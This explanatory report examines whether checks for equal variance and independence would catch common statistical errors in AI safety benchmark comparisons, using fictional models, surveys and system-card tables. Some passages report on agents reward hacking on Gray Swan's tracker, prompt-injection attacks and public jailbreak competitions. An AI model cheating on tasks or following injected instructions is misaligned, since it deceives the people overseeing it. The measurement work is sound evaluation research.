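# Assumption checks for AI safety benchmark comparisons: would guided tests of equal variance and independence catch the common errors?

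## What do the statistics of a model comparison assume?

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks that measures how often an AI model does something its developers want to prevent, such as helping with a harmful request. Developers, outside auditors and government institutes run benchmarks on two or more models and usually report a pair of percentages and a claim that one model is safer than the other. Other prompts, or a second attempt at the same prompts, would have given slightly different percentages, so the claim needs statistical support.

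The tests used to compare models are mostly standard ones from the first half of the twentieth century, and each is valid only under certain conditions. Two of these conditions, equal variances and independence, cause most of the trouble. Equal variances means that scores are equally spread out in both groups, and independence means that one observation carries no information about another's random error. When a condition fails, statistical software still prints a result, which may overstate or understate the evidence for a difference.

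### Items, runs and scores

An item is one question, prompt or task in a benchmark, and a run is one attempt by a model at an item. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI bodies, instead calls a single attempt a "trial" and uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations. Several runs of the same item can give different answers, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering the model's temperature setting, but according to the same guidance, outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

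A human or automatic grader then scores each response. In the simplest case, an unsafe response scores 1 and a safe one scores 0, so the average over all items is the violation rate, the share of items on which the model gives an unsafe response.

This fictional example is used throughout. Two models, A and B, each receive the same 200 harmful requests once. Model A gives an unsafe response to 20 of them and model B to 32, so the violation rates are 10% and 16%. Is B less safe, or would the six-percentage-point gap disappear with another 200 requests?

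### Why an evaluation counts as a sample

B failed more often on those 200 responses, and no inference is needed to say so. But people who read benchmark results nearly always want to know about requests that nobody has tried yet. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit by assuming that the items are a random sample from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of possible items. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to that paper, calls it a "question universe". The measured violation rate then estimates the rate across that universe.

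Under this supposition, a model's score on item *i* has two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the model would get on the item over endlessly many runs, and ε_i is the random part that belongs to one particular run. Suppose that model A, over many runs, answers request 17 unsafely one time in ten. Then x is 0.1, any single run scores either 0 or 1, and ε is either −0.1 or 0.9. The benchmark average therefore moves for two reasons, the choice of items and the luck of each run. Miller adds the two up: with *n* independent items and one run each, the variance of the average is the variance of x plus the average variance of ε, all divided by *n*. (Variance is the usual measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean.)

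Not every analyst wants to generalise this far. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar items. A chart in *New Report*, NIST's overview of the work, shows results on a set of hard science questions. The intervals are wider for generalized accuracy because they also allow for the selection of items. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the broader universe. For A and B, the data might support "B did worse on these 200 requests" but not "B does worse on requests of this kind", which is the claim the usual formulas test.

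The assumption that items are drawn at random is convenient but false, since nobody has a complete list of harmful requests to draw from. It also supports generalising only to more items of the same sort. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes this from the larger generalisation to differently worded items, other task formats and real use. Adding items and tightening the intervals makes the narrower generalisation more precise but doesn't strengthen the larger one.

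### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

The standard error is the estimated typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. For a violation rate *p* measured on *n* independent items with one run each, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

which comes to about 2.1 percentage points for model A and 2.6 for model B. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. *Safety Game* (2025), which tests a method for making a model's answers safer, reports standard errors below 0.47 points on the 11,435 items of SafetyBench. It also uses a set of only 221 items, and there the same formula allows a standard error of up to 3.4 points. Many differences that people would like to detect are smaller than that.

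A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured value to 1.96 above it, which is roughly 5.8% to 14.2% for A and 10.9% to 21.1% for B. If analysts repeatedly computed such intervals in valid applications, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. People commonly misread the 95% as the probability that one particular interval contains the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain they can be that an interval contains the true value.

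To compare two models as if they were two independent samples, the analyst adds the squared standard errors and takes the square root. For A and B, this gives a standard error for the difference of √(2.12² + 2.59²), or about 3.35 points. The observed gap of 6 points is 1.79 standard errors from zero, a z-score that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 12.6 points, which just includes zero.

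*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of getting a test statistic (here the z-score) at least as large as the one observed if every assumption in the calculation holds, including the assumption of no difference. A p-value of 0.07 therefore means that if A and B had the same underlying violation rate, and the other assumptions held, a gap of six points or more in either direction would occur about seven times in a hundred. It does not mean there is a 7% chance that the models are equally safe.

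Greenland and colleagues argue that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind the calculation at once, including "no difference", and cannot show which one is false. People usually treat a small p-value as evidence against "no difference" alone and take the other assumptions as given. A p-value of 0.01 could mean that B is less safe than A, but it could equally mean that the analyst used a formula for 200 unrelated scores on 200 related ones.

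By convention, an analyst declares a difference when the p-value is 0.05 or below. A false positive (a Type I error) is declaring a difference between two models when there is none, and if the test's assumptions hold, the 0.05 threshold limits its rate to 5%. A missed difference (a Type II error) is failing to detect a real one. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and it is often low. If B's true violation rate is six points above A's and the standard error is 3.35 points, a test on 200 items would reach the threshold only about 43% of the time. The true gap would have to be around 9.4 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. In Miller's example, which uses a paired analysis and assumes no run-to-run variation, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 items. The p-value of 0.07 for A and B is therefore poor evidence that the two models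 are equally safe.

### What each test computes

Student's t-test divides the difference between two means by a standard error that pools the two groups' variances. With group sizes n₁ and n₂ and sample variances s₁² and s₂², Derrick, Toher and White (2016), in *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust*, give formulas equivalent to these:

pooled variance: s_p² = [ (n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂² ] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

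pooled standard error: SE = s_p √( 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ )

Pooling makes sense if both groups share one true variance, since each group then helps to estimate it. Welch's t-test drops that condition and keeps the variances apart:

separate-variance standard error: SE = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

The two tests also differ in their degrees of freedom, a number that sets how large the ratio must be to count as significant (fewer degrees of freedom, higher bar). Student's test has n₁ + n₂ − 2. Welch's test estimates the number from the data:

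ν = ( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )² / [ (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ]

When the groups are the same size, Student's and Welch's tests have the same standard error. A and B are the same size, so although their variances look different (about 0.090 and 0.135), both formulas give a standard error of 3.36 points. This is slightly above 3.35 because sample variances divide by n − 1. Student's test has 398 degrees of freedom and Welch's has about 383, a difference too small to matter here, and both p-values are again about 0.07.

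Both tests also assume normality, meaning that the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Scores of zero and one don't, but in practice the tests only require the *average* score to be roughly normally distributed. With many independent items it generally is, by the central limit theorem. *Statistics decrypted*, a step-by-step guide for medical researchers, likewise notes that normality matters less to the t-test as samples grow. The approximation requires more items when violation rates are very close to 0% or 100%.

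The paired t-test instead uses the difference between the two models' scores on each item. It divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of items. Because the test uses only this one set of differences, it doesn't assume that the two models' scores have equal variances. The two scores on an item can be correlated to any degree, but the differences must be independent across items.

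McNemar's test serves the same purpose for paired yes/no outcomes. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version. The analyst counts the items that only the first model gets right and the items that only the second gets right, and ignores those on which they agree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. In AI safety work, *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used the test to compare how often a model handled authorised and unauthorised requests correctly when it had information about who was asking and when it did not.

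The failure totals for A and B do not determine the result of McNemar's test. B has 12 more failures than A, but the number of requests that exactly one model fails could be anywhere from 12, if B fails every request that A fails, to 52, if they never fail the same request.

Ordinary regression looks more elaborate and often is not. Put all 400 scores in one column, mark each row 0 for model A or 1 for model B, and fit

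score = a + b × model + error

The slope *b* is the difference in violation rates, 0.06. The standard formula for its uncertainty assumes that the errors are independent and have the same variance in every row, and it reproduces Student's t-test exactly. Adding a term for each item changes the test. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the question that all models share, and noise. With two models, the test of the model effect is then equivalent to the paired t-test. Knowing that an analysis is a regression is therefore little help in identifying its assumptions, which depend on the terms in the equation.

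| Test | What it computes | Needs equal variances? | Needs independence within each group? | Needs independence between groups? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's t-test | Difference in means over the pooled standard error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Welch's t-test | Difference in means over the separate-variance standard error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paired t-test | Average item-by-item difference over its standard error | No | Differences must be independent across items | No |
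| McNemar's test | Split of the items on which exactly one model fails | No | Pairs must be independent across items | No |
| Ordinary regression, model as the only predictor | Same as Student's t-test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Independence within a group and between groups

The last two columns of the table separate conditions that textbooks often treat as one. Laerd Statistics' *Independent t-test using SPSS Statistics*, a widely read tutorial, covers both in one sentence, which says there should be no relationship between the observations in each group or between the groups.

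Independence within a group concerns one model's 200 scores. Suppose the benchmark contains 40 harmful requests, each in five different wordings. If model A complies with one wording, it will probably comply with the others, so its 200 scores hold less information than scores on 200 unrelated requests would. Statisticians call a set of related observations like these a cluster. Several runs of the same item also form a cluster.

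Independence between groups means that A's scores are unrelated to B's. In medicine the two groups are usually different people, so their scores are unrelated unless the study is designed to link them. *The bread and butter of statistical analysis "t-test"* lists, as one misuse of the two-sample test, applying it when the same subjects receive one treatment and later another. Comparing two models on a shared benchmark has the same structure, with the items as subjects and the models as treatments. A request that is hard for one model to refuse is often hard for the other too, but the two-sample formulas assume that each model faced its own unrelated sample of requests. They therefore count, in the words of *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), "the variation between easy and hard tasks twice". The p-value of 0.07 for A and B comes from such a formula, and a paired analysis could change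 it considerably, depending on which requests the two models failed.

A benchmark can violate independence between groups, independence within groups, or both. Both conditions hold if two models are tested on separate random halves of a large pool of unrelated items. If both models are tested on the same unrelated items, only independence between groups fails. If the pool consists of families of reworded items and each model gets different families, only independence within groups fails.

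### The textbook workflow

Students and researchers outside statistics usually choose a test by following a guided workflow rather than by reasoning from first principles. A guided workflow is a fixed sequence of checks, in software or on paper, that leads to a test. For two groups, the analyst usually tests for normality, tests for equal variances, confirms independence and then chooses a test.

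Pearce and Derrick, in *Preliminary Testing*, draw a typical decision tree in which preliminary tests check assumptions and their results decide which main test the analyst runs. For example, the Shapiro–Wilk test checks normality, and Levene's test checks for equal variances by comparing how far the scores in each group lie from that group's centre. If the data pass both checks, the tree leads to Student's t-test. If the data are normal but the variances are unequal, it leads to Welch's t-test. If normality fails, it leads to either the Mann–Whitney test, which works on ranks, or the Yuen–Welch test, depending on the variances. The tree has no branch for independence. Statisticians disagree about whether these preliminary tests improve the final answer.

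Fuller versions of the workflow mention independence but leave the analyst to confirm it. Laerd Statistics calls it "more of a study design issue than something you can test for", and another page of the tutorial lists it among the three assumptions that SPSS, a common statistics package, cannot test. SPSS can check the other three. A checklist from National University tells students to look at the study design and ask whether any person's score depends on someone else's, but adds that the assumption "is often not an issue". That may be fair for a survey of strangers, but it is poor advice for comparing two models that have answered the same 200 requests.

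*Australian Community and Health Professionals Perceptions of Equine-Assisted Psychotherapy*, which compares two groups totalling 199 people, shows how a researcher might write up these steps. It reports plots, a Shapiro–Wilk p-value of 0.09, skewness and kurtosis to check normality. It then reports a Levene p-value of 0.02 for equal variances, and so uses Welch's t-test. It also states that the independence assumption was met, but gives no number for it. The statement may well be true, but readers have to take it on trust.

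This division of labour exists because a program can compute a variance from a column of scores, but it cannot determine whether rows 17 and 18 are rewordings of one request unless somebody has recorded that. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* works through an ordinary t-test on lymph node sizes, with 70 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.015, and notes that it may look correct to someone who has no information on the design or structure of the data. In *Analysis of t-test misuses and SPSS operations in medical research papers*, Liang, Fu and Wang (2019) give the analyst two tasks, which are to identify the type of experimental design and to check whether the data meet the test's preconditions. A program can check most of the preconditions from the scores, but identifying the design requires answering questions about how the data were produced, here called design questions,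 which nobody can answer from the scores alone.

Tools of this kind are starting to appear in AI evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a package that reads a spreadsheet of items, models and scores and automatically selects the interval and the test. A screen that tests for equal variances and asks the user to confirm independence would be easy to add. Would it prevent most of the errors that analysts commonly make when they compare models on safety benchmarks?

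## What statistical errors appear in published safety comparisons?

Two recent surveys of benchmark papers suggest that the most common error is to run no statistical test at all. The surveys provide much less information about tests that analysts run incorrectly, so the evidence for those errors comes from individual publications, such as the reports that developers release with new models.

### What the surveys counted

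Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They selected the papers from 46,114 articles using a keyword search of titles and abstracts, a language model filter and a final review by 29 experts, who answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. They found that 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

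The reliability of the 16% depends on how consistently reviewers classified the papers. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On a yes/no question, that score would mean disagreeing on about 24% of papers, which is more than the 16% itself. But the average covers 30 questions, some of them matters of judgement, such as whether a definition is contested. Whether a paper contains a statistical test is easier to settle, so agreement on that question was probably better.

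The sample also does not closely match safety comparisons. Only 8.1% of the papers, about 36, concern alignment, and the share of these that used statistics could be higher or lower than in the full sample. The newest papers date from 2024, when Miller published the error bar recommendations described earlier, so the sample would not reflect any improvement since then.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) covers 210 benchmarks, all of them for safety. In 79%, the main or only measure is a proportion of yes/no outcomes, such as the share of attacks that succeed. Uncertainty is acknowledged in 94%, but this standard is much easier to meet than the one behind the 16% figure, since a sentence warning that the grader makes mistakes is enough. Most of the practical effort to deal with uncertainty goes into the graders, for example by having several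 vote on each response. Few benchmarks use repeated runs or reworded prompts to measure other sources of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues write that benchmarks typically report point estimates without confidence intervals, but they don't count the exceptions. They describe their hand-coded figures as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

Neither survey counted violated assumptions. Bean and colleagues would have included a paper in their 16% even if it ran a two-sample t-test, which assumes independent samples, on two models that had answered the same questions. The 16% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of papers with a sound comparison than to an estimate of that share.

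The surveys do show how often the conditions for an error are present. According to Yu and colleagues, 89% of safety benchmarks use a fixed dataset, so different models are usually tested on the same items and their scores are not independent samples. Bean and colleagues report that 47.5% of benchmarks include synthetic examples generated to make them larger. These examples often share a template or a source, which makes them related items. Only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items. Bean and colleagues also recommend including variations of a prompt, because models are sensitive to wording. This helps a benchmark measure the right thing, but it also creates clusters of related items.

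### System cards

Developers make many of their safety comparisons in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. The claim therefore depends on how Anthropic compares the scores.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, contains many such comparisons. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Many of the tables give a ± value after each percentage without defining it in the caption. The value could be one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval, which is about twice as large.

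Readers can sometimes work out whether a ± is a standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval. Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 299 of 300 harmful prompts about elections, reported as 99.67% with a ± of 0.66 percentage points. The standard error for one failure in 300 is about 0.33 points, so the ± is almost certainly a 95% half-width. The interval also extends to 100.33%, which is impossible. Models with no failures are listed at 100% with no ±, although a model with a true violation rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 prompts.

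It is unclear whether the other tables follow the same convention, and the answer affects the conclusion of at least one comparison. On risky requests related to disordered eating, the harmless response rate was 95.69% (± 0.96) for the new model and 97.88% (± 0.66) for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic concludes that the new model "performed comparably". If the ± is one standard error, a two-sample calculation gives a p-value of 0.06. If it is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, the p-value is about 0.0002, and the new model did worse, with a violation rate of 4.3% against 2.1%. Anthropic may have meant that a two-point gap is too small to matter, which is defensible but different from claiming that the data show no difference.

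The size of the ± can itself be hard to explain. The main test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, but Anthropic does not give the number of prompts alongside the results. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the harmless response rate was 94.67% (± 0.73) for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% (± 0.16) for Claude Opus 5. The first ± is more than four times the second. If both models had answered the same number of independent prompts, the simple formula would make the first only about 1.2 times as large. Either Fable 5.1 gave far fewer responses, perhaps a fifteenth as many, or the two calculations differed in some other way. The gap between the models is statistically significant on either reading of the ±, but readers cannot check the calculation.

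The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has the same format. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reports appropriate behaviour in 69% (± 9) of conversations for Opus 5 and 61% (± 10) for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and describes overall performance in this area as comparable. Even if the ± figures are 95% half-widths, a two-sample test would detect a difference 80% of the time only if the true gap were about 19 points. The test would probably miss a ten-point difference, so the description "comparable" is weak reassurance.

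Published results of agent tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, often omit confidence intervals. In one such test, Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious coding requests and ran each request ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. An analyst who treated the 610 attempts per model as independent would get a p-value of about 0.0005. If the ten runs of a request always agreed, there would in effect be only 61 observations per model, and the p-value would be 0.27. The correct p-value depends on how much the runs of each request varied, which the table does not show.

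Under many of these tables, Anthropic warns that the bold type marking the best score ignores the margin of error, but doesn't print the margin. Anthropic is sometimes more careful in the discussion. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic calls the results comparable because the difference can't be distinguished from noise. This conclusion is right, especially because all five successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios.

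### Gray Swan's tracker

Independent testers face the same problems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in early December 2026, publishes results for 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a news report on the launch (Faisal, 2026). The total number of runs is probably more than 25 × 5 = 125, because with 125 runs every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, and some are not.

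The tracker's front page shows scores without intervals. This hardly matters for the largest gaps. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. Even if each of the 25 scenarios counts as only one observation, the standard error of the higher figure can't exceed about 10 points, so the 62-point gap is far larger than chance would explain. Intervals matter more when scores are close. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, only 0.3 points behind Astra. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%, so the order of these two models could depend on a few runs of one scenario.

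Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which succeeded. If the messages were independent, the standard error of that rate would be less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But all 157,308 successes came from only 1,179 of the participants. Each person's attempts form a cluster, since someone who finds a trick that works will presumably use it again.

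The table below shows how much each publisher reports about a selection of these tests.

| Source | Test | Items | Runs per item | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Harmful requests, 16 policy areas | Not given with the results | Not given with the results | ±, not defined in the caption |
| Anthropic | Harmful election prompts | 300 | Not given; the figures fit one | ±, fits a 95% half-width |
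| Anthropic | Malicious coding requests | 61 | 10 | None in the table |
| Anthropic | Malicious computer use | 112 | Not given with the results | None in the table |
| Anthropic | Prompt injection, coding | 40 scenarios | 200 attempts | None in the table |
| Gray Swan | Reward hacking | 25 scenarios | 5 per variant | None on the front page |

### Misread error bars

Error bars can mislead too. Arawjo argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI developers who draw error bars nearly always extend them one standard error in each direction. These bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, but people read them as close to certain to contain it.

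The fictional models A and B illustrate the problem. With bars of one standard error, A's violation rate runs from 7.9% to 12.1% and B's from 13.4% to 18.6%, so a chart would show a clear gap between them. With 95% intervals, the bars overlap between 10.9% and 14.2%. Both charts use the same data, and the p-value is 0.07 in either case.

Overlap is also an unreliable test when the bars are 95% intervals. Arawjo notes that two such bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so bars can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. For bars of one standard error that just touch, the p-value is about 0.16 if the bars are equally long and the samples independent. Someone who takes a gap between bars as the sign of a significant difference will therefore find too many differences on charts with standard-error bars and miss some on charts with 95% intervals. An interval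 for the difference avoids the problem, but the system-card tables discussed above give a separate ± for each model.

Arawjo gives several examples of poor labelling. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, prints a ± without saying what it represents. The research group Epoch AI labels its error bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. Anthropic describes one set of bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", but doesn't say whether they show a standard error or an interval. Bootstrapping means redrawing the data at random many times to see how much the average varies. If "within problems" means that Anthropic redrew only the runs of each problem, the bars reflect variation between runs but not the choice of problems, and they would be too short for a claim about other problems of the same kind. The one clear exception in the post is METR, an independent evaluator,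 which labels its bars as 95% intervals.

These charts mostly concern capabilities rather than safety, and Arawjo came across them during ordinary reading. They show that the error happens at well-known organisations, but estimating how often would require a systematic sample. Better labels might not be enough to fix the problem. Arawjo cites 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher in which people drew more accurate conclusions from bars that fade out gradually than from hard-edged bars, which encourage people to treat every value as simply inside or outside.

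### Seven errors

The numbers in this list identify the errors in the rest of the discussion.

1. The analyst runs no test and gives no interval. This is the only error on the list with a measured frequency. Bean and colleagues found neither tests nor uncertainty estimates in 84% of benchmark papers, although most of those papers were not about safety.

2. The error bars have no label, or readers misread them. Arawjo's examples and the undefined ± in the system cards are cases of missing labels. Neither survey counted them.

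3. The analyst ignores pairing and treats two models' scores on the same items as separate samples, which usually makes a difference look less certain than it is. Reporting a separate ± for each model invites readers to do this. On 112 malicious computer-use tasks, Anthropic reports refusal rates of 85.71% for Mythos 5.1 and 93.75% for Opus 5. With one attempt per task, a two-sample test would give a p-value of about 0.05, and a paired analysis could fall clearly on either side of the threshold. The opportunity for this error is very common, given that 89% of safety benchmarks use fixed data, but its frequency is unknown.

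4. The analyst counts related items as independent, which usually makes a score look more precise than it is. Likely sources are prompts translated into several languages, scenarios that share an environment and synthetic variations on one request. The frequency of this error is also unknown.

5. The analyst counts repeated runs of an item as if they were separate items, with a similar effect. The 610 attempts at 61 coding requests and the 8,000 attacks on 40 scenarios would both tempt an analyst to do so. Anthropic avoids part of the problem in the second case by also reporting the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. These cases show the temptation rather than the error, because the tables contain no intervals that could be wrong.

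6. The analyst uses a normal approximation on a small sample, or for a rate very close to 0% or 100%. The interval that reaches 100.33% is a clear case. Safety benchmarks are especially prone to this, because a good model fails rarely.

7. The analyst pools unequal variances, as Student's t-test does. This is the error that a test for equal variances targets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Neither survey counted it, and the system-card tables that print a ± give each model its own, which involves no pooling. The conditions for it are common, since 79% of safety benchmarks rely on yes/no outcomes, whose variance depends on the violation rate and therefore usually differs between models.

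Neither survey reanalysed published scores, so neither shows how many conclusions a correct analysis would overturn. Finding out would require every model's score on every item and a record of which items are related. Totals aren't enough, as the example of models A and B showed. Outsiders may also find this information hard to get. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, which means nobody outside the company can check which ones are related.

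## Would checking for equal variances catch an invalid comparison?

Levene's test is meant to prevent error 7, the pooling of unequal variances. How much that error can distort a safety comparison depends on the kind of score and on whether the two groups are the same size. The error has almost no effect on the most common kind of benchmark, where every item gets a yes/no score and both models answer every item.

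### Yes/no scores

The variance of yes/no scores is p(1 − p), where *p* is the violation rate. That gives 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 for model A and 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134 for model B (0.135 with the sample formula).

It follows that two models with the same violation rate also have the same variance. A false positive can only happen when the true rates are equal, and in that case the variances are equal too. With one run per item and independent scores, then, unequal variances cannot cause a false positive. They can still distort a confidence interval, or the chance of detecting a real difference, but not when both models answer the same number of items. With *n* items each, Student's squared standard error is

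[ (s₁² + s₂²) / 2 ] × (2 / n) = s₁²/n + s₂²/n

and the right-hand side is Welch's, which is why both formulas gave 3.36 points for A and B.

With two groups, Levene's test for equal variances is Student's t-test applied to each score's distance from the centre of its group. The Brown–Forsythe version, a common choice, uses the median as the centre. When a model responds unsafely to fewer than half of the requests, its median score is 0, so each score's distance from the median is the score itself. If this holds for both models, the check runs Student's t-test on the original scores and gives the same p-value as the main test. For A and B, the p-value is 0.07 for both "equal variances" and "equal violation rates".

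An analyst who follows the textbook rule chooses a test based on the equal-variance check. If Student's p-value is above 0.05, the check's p-value is too, so the analyst keeps Student's test and finds no difference. If Student's p-value is 0.05 or below, the variances appear unequal and the analyst switches to Welch's test. The analyst therefore declares a difference only when both tests find one. With equal numbers of items, Welch's p-value is never smaller than Student's, because the statistic is the same and the degrees of freedom are the same or fewer. The two steps together thus always give the same verdict as Welch's test alone.

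When the two rates lie on opposite sides of 50%, the median is 0 for one model and 1 for the other, so the check compares the first model's share of unsafe responses with the second model's share of safe ones. In effect, it tests whether the two violation rates add up to 100%. Suppose one fictional model responds unsafely to 90 of 200 requests (45%) and another to 110 of 200 (55%). The check gives a p-value of 1, which is reasonable because both variances are 0.2475. The main test gives 0.046. If both rates are above 50%, both medians are 1, and the check repeats the main test as before.

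Some software, including SPSS, uses the mean as the centre instead, which makes the check far too sensitive on yes/no scores. The average distance from the mean is 2p(1 − p), or 0.180 for A and 0.269 for B, and the p-value for equal variances is about 0.0003. The test treats the distances as separate measurements although they all depend on the same estimated mean, so its statistic is about twice as large as Student's. Two equally safe models would fail this check roughly a third of the time, unless their rates are close to 50%. A and B therefore pass the check in one program and fail it badly in another, but the conclusion doesn't change because Student's and Welch's tests both give a p-value of 0.07.

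### Groups of different sizes

The two standard errors differ when one group is larger. Suppose the evaluators had tried only 50 requests on model B, perhaps because it is expensive to run, and 8 drew an unsafe response, so the rates are still 10% and 16%. Student's standard error for the difference is now 5.0 percentage points and Welch's is 5.7. Pooling gives most of the weight to A's 200 less variable scores, although most of the uncertainty comes from B's 50. This can also happen when an analyst compares subgroups of a benchmark, such as 20 requests in one language with 180 in another.

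Variances can differ more when scores are not yes/no, because two models can have the same average and very different spreads. An agent test might record the cost of the damage an agent causes, or a grader might rate the severity of each harmful answer from 0 to 100. One model may then do a little damage on every attempt while another usually does none and occasionally does a lot. Averaging yes/no scores over several runs has a similar effect. Suppose one model always fails the same 10% of requests, and another has a 10% chance of failing each request on each run. Both have a violation rate of 10%, but over ten runs the first model's item averages have a variance of 0.09 and the second's have a variance of 0.009.

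Unequal variances can seriously distort a comparison when the groups also differ in size. In *Hazards in Choosing Between Pooled and Separate-Variances t Tests*, Zimmerman and Zumbo (2009) simulated 50,000 pairs of normally distributed samples for each of many conditions. In one set of simulations, the groups had 10 and 60 members and the same true mean. When the smaller group's standard deviation was 1.8 times the larger group's, Student's test produced false positives almost 19% of the time, while Welch's test stayed close to 5%.

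If the 60 scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the 10 scores have one of 1.8, the difference between the two averages has a true standard error of √(1.8²/10 + 1²/60), or 0.58. Student's t-test estimates a pooled variance mostly from the 60 less variable scores, so it typically gives a standard error of only 0.39. The t statistic is therefore about 50% too large, and a test meant to produce false positives 5% of the time produces them 18% or 19% of the time.

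If the larger group varies more, Student's test instead overestimates the standard error, giving about 0.59 when the true value is 0.39. By this calculation, false positives fall to around 0.3%, but a real difference must be about 40% larger than Welch's test would require before it counts as significant. So an evaluator who has ten runs of a new, erratic agent and 60 of an older, steadier one will tend to find differences that aren't there, but will tend to miss real ones if the older agent is the erratic one.

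Even a small difference in spread can distort the false positive rate. With groups of 10 and 60, Zimmerman and Zumbo found that a standard-deviation ratio of only 1.1 moved the rate for Student's test to about 7% when the smaller group was more variable and 3.5% when the larger group was. With groups of 10 and 100, even a ratio of 1.05 had a considerable effect. They also warn against running both Student's and Welch's tests and reporting whichever is significant, a habit that software encourages by printing both results. At a ratio of 1.1, with the smaller group more variable, this raised false positives to about 8%, worse than Student's test alone.

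Equal group sizes protect the t-test well against unequal variances when scores are roughly normal, but less well when they are skewed. Zimmerman (2004), in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances*, reports that for many non-normal distributions, especially skewed ones, equal sizes do not make the t-test safe, contrary to the textbook claim. Costs and severity ratings are usually skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. Switching to Welch's test can't help much, because the two tests are nearly the same when group sizes are equal.

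Welch's test can also mislead on safety benchmarks when a model has no failures in a small sample. Suppose a fictional model C receives only 20 harmful requests and refuses them all, while A fails 20 of its 200 as before. C's sample variance is zero, so Welch's formula treats C's violation rate as known exactly and gives a p-value below 0.00001. But a model with A's violation rate of 10% would refuse 20 requests in a row about 12% of the time, so C's refusals are not strong evidence that it is safer. Student's test, which pools the variances, gives a p-value of 0.14. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways the same 20 failures could have fallen among the 220 responses, gives 0.23. The median-centred check also has a p-value of 0.14, so the analyst stays with Student's test, the more sensible of the two t-tests here. The check leads to that test only by luck, and an exact test would have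 been the right choice from the start.

### Does testing the variances first help?

For data that aren't yes/no, the equal-variance check and the main test are different calculations, and the check might help. It would have to detect the cases in which Student's test goes wrong, so that the analyst could use Welch's test instead.

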